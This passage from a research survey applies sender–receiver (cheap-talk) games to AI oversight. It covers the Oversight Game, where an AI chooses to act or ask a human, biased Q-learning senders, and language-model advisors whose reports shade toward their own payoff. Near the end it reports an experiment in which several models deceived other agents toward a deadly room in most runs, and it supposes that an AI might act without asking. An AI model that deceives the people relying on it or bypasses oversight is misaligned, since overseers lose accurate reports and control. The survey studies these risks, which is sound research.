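*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) weakens the assumption that the AI and the human have the same payoff. The AI repeatedly chooses whether to act or ask, while the human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. The human can intervene only if the AI asks and she has chosen to oversee it. Both see the full state, so neither has private information about it to report.

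They assume that the game is a Markov potential game. This means that when either party changes its own policy, its expected payoff changes by the same amount as a single shared function, called the potential. Each party's expected payoff is therefore the potential plus a term that its own policy can't affect. For example, the AI could get extra payoff whenever the human trusts it, because that depends on her policy.

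They also assume that being asked doesn't in itself benefit the human, which they call the ask-burden assumption. Suppose the human's policy is fixed and the AI gains by acting in some state instead of asking. The AI's extra term stays the same, so its whole gain must come from the potential, which the human shares. Under the ask-burden assumption, her extra term doesn't fall either, so a change toward autonomy that benefits the AI can't harm her.

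This allows some differences in payoffs, but not the bias in the File Deletion example. Consider a single action worth U to the human and U + b to the AI. If the human oversees and would stop the action, the AI gains U + b by acting instead of asking, so the potential must rise by U + b. If the AI asks, the human gains U by trusting it instead of overseeing, so the potential must rise by U. Both changes start from the same point and lead to outcomes in which the action happens. Once it happens, neither party's payoff depends on whether the AI asked or the human trusted it, so the potential must be the same in both outcomes, which is possible only if b is zero.

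Overman and Bayati also give approximate results that cover such a bias. If the two parties' expected payoffs never differ by more than δ, the human gains whenever the AI gains more than 2δ by acting instead of asking. A smaller gain for the AI may leave the human worse off.

In another version, each party's reward in each round is a shared amount plus a private amount between −κ and κ. With a discount factor of γ, a change of policy can change the total value of one party's private rewards by at most 2κ/(1 − γ). So if the AI gains from acting, the total value of the shared rewards falls by at most 2κ/(1 − γ). The human's private rewards can also fall by at most that amount, so she loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ) in total.

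The bound shrinks in proportion to the private rewards, so it is continuous at zero. But it grows as future rounds matter more. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 400 times the largest private reward in a single round.

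## 2023 to 2026: What learning algorithms and language models do at and near zero bias

Cheap-talk theory allows many equilibria at zero bias and at any small positive bias, so it can't predict which equilibrium two actual systems would play. Researchers have tried to find out by training simple learning algorithms on the uniform–quadratic model and by having language models play the sender.

### A sender that learns by trial and error

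In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the sender with Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. In their simulations, the state takes one of 21 values from 0 to 1, spaced 0.05 apart. There are 21 messages, none with a built-in meaning.

The algorithm keeps an estimate of the payoff for every pair of a state and a message. After each round, it updates the estimate for the pair it used, moving it 5% of the way toward the payoff it received. It usually sends the message with the highest estimate, but it also picks messages at random, often at first and about once in a thousand rounds by the end.

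The receiver always knows the algorithm's current policy and responds optimally. She can't tell when it is experimenting, and she doesn't try to influence what it learns.

At zero bias, babbling is unstable under these conditions. Suppose the robot uses each message equally often in every state, so the operator always sets 0.50. By chance, the robot starts sending one message slightly more often when the state is 0.80. The operator's response to that message rises slightly above 0.50, which makes the message a little better to send at 0.80 and a little worse at 0.20. The robot then uses it more at 0.80 and less at 0.20, and her response rises further. This process requires an operator who reacts to even the slightest information, because her response would stay at 0.50 if she ignored every message.

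Calvano and colleagues prove that if learning settles at zero bias, it settles close to an equilibrium with three properties. States that share a message are next to each other, the middle state shares its message with no other state, and neighboring groups differ in size by at most one state. In the continuous model, all groups at zero bias must be the same size, but a grid allows small differences.

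These properties limit how bad the outcome can be. In the worst case with 21 states, the robot identifies 0.50 and 0.55 exactly and puts the higher states into groups of two, three and four. The grouping below 0.50 mirrors this. The operator's expected loss is about 0.0018, compared with 0.0917 under babbling, so she gets 98% of the possible gain from communication. The guaranteed share approaches 100% as the grid gets finer.

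### Why the algorithm misses full revelation

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations at zero bias. Runs ended with 98.0% to 99.5% of the possible gain when they started from babbling, and 98.5% to 99.7% when they started from full revelation. None ended at full revelation, even though it is best for both parties.

Experimentation causes states to share messages. Suppose the robot has a separate message for each state but sends a random message 10% of the time. When the operator gets the message for 0.05, she allows for a possible experiment and sets her action to 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095. The message for 0 leads her to choose 0.05. A robot in state 0.05 therefore does better by sending the message for 0, and the two states end up sharing a message. Larger groups then build up at both ends of the range.

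On this grid, such exaggeration is worthwhile only if the robot experiments more than about 5% of the time, far above the final rate in the simulations. The resulting groups form early, when experiments are frequent. They are still an equilibrium after experiments become rare, so the algorithm can get stuck there. When Calvano and colleagues reduced experimentation very slowly, the algorithm nearly always reached full revelation.

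Random errors helped the biased robot in Blume, Board and Kawamura's noisy-channel example by offsetting its bias, but here they only do harm because the robot is unbiased.

### Why learning never settles at a larger bias

Calvano and colleagues also prove that if the bias is more than half the distance between neighboring states, learning doesn't settle at any equilibrium. With 21 states, that threshold is 0.025.

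The proof depends on messages that the robot doesn't normally use. In the standard model, the operator is free to interpret such a message in any way. Here, the robot sends it when experimenting and is equally likely to do so in any state, so the operator responds with 0.50.

With a bias of 0.1, for example, one equilibrium on this grid puts the states from 0 to 0.30 in one group and those from 0.35 to 1 in another. The operator responds with 0.15 and 0.675. A robot in state 0.40 wants 0.50 and can get it by sending an unused message. Once it learns to do so, the equilibrium breaks down. The robot could use every message by treating several as interchangeable, but small differences in how it used them would then grow, as they do under babbling.

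In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the robot's language keeps changing. The highest states share one or more messages. Below a cutoff, the robot in each state learns to copy a message from a higher state, and in the higher states it switches to other messages. The lowest state's old message falls out of use, so the operator starts to read it as 0.50. The robot then adopts that message in states near the middle, and the cycle continues.

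At any moment, though, the messages identify the states below the cutoff almost exactly. The operator knows the current code, so she sets nearly the right speed. On average, both parties do better than in the best equilibrium. The robot still doesn't get the extra speed it wants, but during the cycle its messages are much less vague than in that equilibrium.

This result extends to a receiver who has to learn the code, as long as she learns faster than the sender. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that if she learned more slowly, communication would become less informative and might collapse into babbling. A human operator could easily learn more slowly than the robot if engineers often retrain it.

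### Whether payoffs jump too

The theorem shows that stability changes abruptly at a bias of 0.025 rather than at zero, and this threshold approaches zero only as the grid gets finer. The theorem doesn't show whether payoffs also change abruptly, and Calvano and colleagues don't report payoffs near the threshold. The smallest bias they name in their simulations is 0.1, four times the threshold.

A large jump in payoffs at the threshold seems unlikely, but nobody has tested this directly. Just above the threshold, the best equilibrium puts the 21 states into groups of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, which gives the operator about 95.5% of the possible gain. If the cycles also beat the best equilibrium there, as they do at 0.1 and 0.2, her payoff could fall by at most 4.5 percentage points at the threshold. On a finer grid, the threshold is lower and the best equilibrium there is closer to full revelation,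 so the largest possible drop would be smaller.

The best speed at which to reduce experimentation also depends on whether there is a bias. Reducing it very slowly leads to full revelation at zero bias, but lowers the sender's payoff in the simulations with a positive bias. A designer who hopes the bias is zero but isn't sure may therefore prefer to reduce experimentation faster and accept slightly imperfect communication if the goals match.

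### When both parties learn

Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, let the receiver learn by trial and error too. Their game has six states spaced 0.2 apart, six messages and 11 possible actions. They simulated the game 1,000 times at each of many biases between 0 and 0.5, and ran each simulation for up to ten million rounds.

Play nearly always converged to an equilibrium instead of cycling. One likely reason is that experimentation eventually dies out in these simulations. Calvano and colleagues keep a small amount of experimentation going forever, which gives unused messages a meaning and breaks up the equilibria.

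The sender conveyed steadily less information as the bias rose. Because of the gaps between states, truth-telling remains an equilibrium for biases up to 0.1, but the algorithms reached it only when the bias was nearly zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they had already moved to the equilibrium that is the best available for biases just above 0.1. In that equilibrium, the sender identifies state 0 but groups 0.2 with 0.4, and 0.6 with 0.8 and 1. The receiver gets about 86% of the possible gain.

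Learned communication therefore got worse sooner than it had to, but gradually, with no sudden drop at zero bias. For biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the algorithms reached the best or second-best equilibrium, and they tended to do better when they experimented more. Economists' usual assumption that the parties play the most informative equilibrium was only partly right for these algorithms.

The main findings held with three or nine states and with other payoff functions. The one exception was that when low states were more common than high ones, the receiver sometimes did worse than if she had ignored the sender. Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for this.

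### Language models that know their bias

The algorithms in these simulations acquire their bias from their rewards and start without a language. *Truthful AI Advisors* instead tests language models that already share a language with the receiver and whose bias is stated in a prompt.

The researchers gave each model the state and its payoff formula and asked for one short message. They tested eight models at biases of 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, with 200 states at each bias. They used three versions of the prompt: a neutral one, one with an instruction to maximize the model's own payoff, and one with an emphasis on honesty. Including follow-up experiments, they collected 39,569 responses.

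They measured how informative the messages were by dividing the range into 20 equal bins and calculating how much a message reduces uncertainty about which bin contains the state. This measure, *normalized mutual information*, is 1 if the message always identifies the bin and 0 if it conveys nothing. The table's averages for the models exclude Llama-3.3-70B because it broke the required format in 16% of its responses.

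| Bias | Information, models | Information, best equilibrium | Sender's loss, models (median) | Sender's loss, best equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.996 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.960 | 0.529 | 0.0001 | 0.0034 |
| 0.04 | 0.907 | 0.327 | 0.0016 | 0.0148 |
| 0.08 | 0.852 | 0.221 | 0.0075 | 0.0327 |
| 0.12 | 0.815 | 0.183 | 0.0163 | 0.0496 |

At zero bias, the models reported the state exactly. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of the state plus the bias. For example, if the state was 0.50, a model would typically report 0.51. Prompts that told the models to maximize their own payoff produced almost the same reports as prompts that stressed honesty.

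A receiver who knows the bias can subtract it from the report and recover the state. A receiver who takes the report literally chooses the action θ + b, the same as under delegation, and loses b². Neither receiver faces the broad intervals that the theory predicts.

Like the human subjects in the experiment Crawford describes, the models revealed more than the best equilibrium predicts. Their strategy stops after the first step of exaggeration, so it isn't an equilibrium.

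The models' information score fell by only 0.036 between biases of 0 and 0.01, so their behavior shows little sign of a jump. The score for the best equilibrium fell by almost half over the same interval, but the receiver's expected loss in that equilibrium rises only from 0 to 0.0033, so the change is less abrupt for the receiver than the score suggests. The smallest positive bias tested on the models was 0.01.

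### Why honesty was the best strategy here

The receiver in this benchmark was a statistical procedure, or *decoder*, that learned from the recorded messages and states what each message meant. The researchers fitted it separately for each model, bias and prompt. If a model added 0.01 to every report, the decoder learned to subtract it, and it would have done the same for 0.05.

A model therefore couldn't gain by exaggerating. In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender is tempted to exaggerate because the receiver's interpretation stays the same when the sender changes its message. In this experiment, the interpretation adapted to whatever the model did, as if the model had committed to its strategy in advance. Full revelation lowers the sender's payoff by b², and any vagueness lowers it further. *Truthful AI Advisors* acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show what the models would do if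 vagueness raised their payoff.

The decoder also had an advantage that a human operator may lack, because it could compare many reports with the true states. An operator who has to act on a robot's first report would need to know the bias already, but the prompt doesn't specify the size of a bias that a model acquires in training.

The receiver always takes the final action in these simulations and in the benchmark. None includes an off switch the sender could bypass, so they test the reports a human would rely on but not whether an AI would defer to the human. A language model that adds 0.01 to every report might still act without asking if it could.

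### Errors in reading the messages

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers told each model how many cells the best equilibrium has. Their planned decoder then gave badly wrong results.

The messages now included labels such as "Interval 7", ranges such as 0.51 to 0.74, and single numbers. The decoder took the first number in each message and fitted one straight line to all of them, so it treated the 7 in a label and the 0.51 in a range as points on the same scale. At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-cell partition in 80% of its messages, but in the analysis it appeared to distinguish only two groups of states.

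The corrected decoder reads a range as its midpoint and a label as the average state in which the model uses it. For GPT-5.5 at a bias of 0.01, this raised the estimated number of cells from two to six and the information score from 0.17 to 0.54, close to the equilibrium value of 0.53. The equilibrium has a seventh cell, but it is so short that few of the 200 states fall in it.

The method for counting cells had a separate error. It added a penalty of 5.3 for each cell to avoid finding cells that weren't there. But additional cells could reduce the total squared error by only about 17, so even a perfect seven-cell sender would have appeared to use two. The researchers fixed this by scaling the errors to the noise in the data. They also checked the text of each message directly, without a decoder.

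Another version of the decoder used only *embeddings*, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. It couldn't recover numbers such as 0.0592, so nearly exact reports looked like babbling. A receiver who misreads a sender's format can lose most of the information in clear messages, whatever the sender's bias.

### Telling models the number of cells

The direct check of the text showed a sharp difference between models that reason at length before answering and those that don't. The table gives the share of messages that stated a correct cell of the best equilibrium, across the four positive biases. For the last column, the researchers gave the models a number of cells that was two too high.

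| Model | Told the correct number | Told a number that was too high |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84–99% | 9–35% |
| GPT-5.5 | 65–80% | 0–2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27–64% | 0–1% |
| Kimi-K3 | 20–45% | 0–1% |
| Four models without extended reasoning | Below 1% | 0% |

No equilibrium has the higher number of cells. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes ignored the instruction and stated the true partition. GPT-5.5 usually followed the instruction and sent labels such as "Interval 9".

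Gemini 3.5 Flash is therefore the only model that showed some sign of working out the partition rather than just filling in the number it was given. Its answer may still be partly recall, since the formula is standard and probably appears in the training data.

Without the hint, none of the models adopted the equilibrium. The reasoning models generally identified the conflict of interest, correctly stating both parties' ideal actions in 41 of 45 test questions. The hint made the messages less informative in 30 of the 32 combinations of model and bias and raised the sender's loss in 29. At a bias of 0.01, the sender's loss is about 34 times as large in the best equilibrium as under full revelation. It was therefore reasonable for the models that could state the partition not to use it with this receiver.

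### Newer models in a game with a sharper conflict

*Four Bridges* (2026) tests newer models in a different game, in which an informed agent knows which room is deadly and can warn or mislead the other agents. In the baseline version, GPT-5.6 Terra behaved deceptively in 6% of its runs as the informed agent, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 did so in every run. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 mostly proposed the deadly room to another agent. Grok 4.6 more often stayed silent or endorsed a plan that put someone in that room.

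The game has no bias that researchers can shrink toward zero, so it doesn't show how these models behave when they are nearly aligned. But it gives a reason not to generalize from the accurate reports in *Truthful AI Advisors*, where deception had no reward. Developers also can't assume related models will behave alike, because the rate of deception ranged from 59% to 100% among the Claude models and from 6% to 90% among the GPT models.
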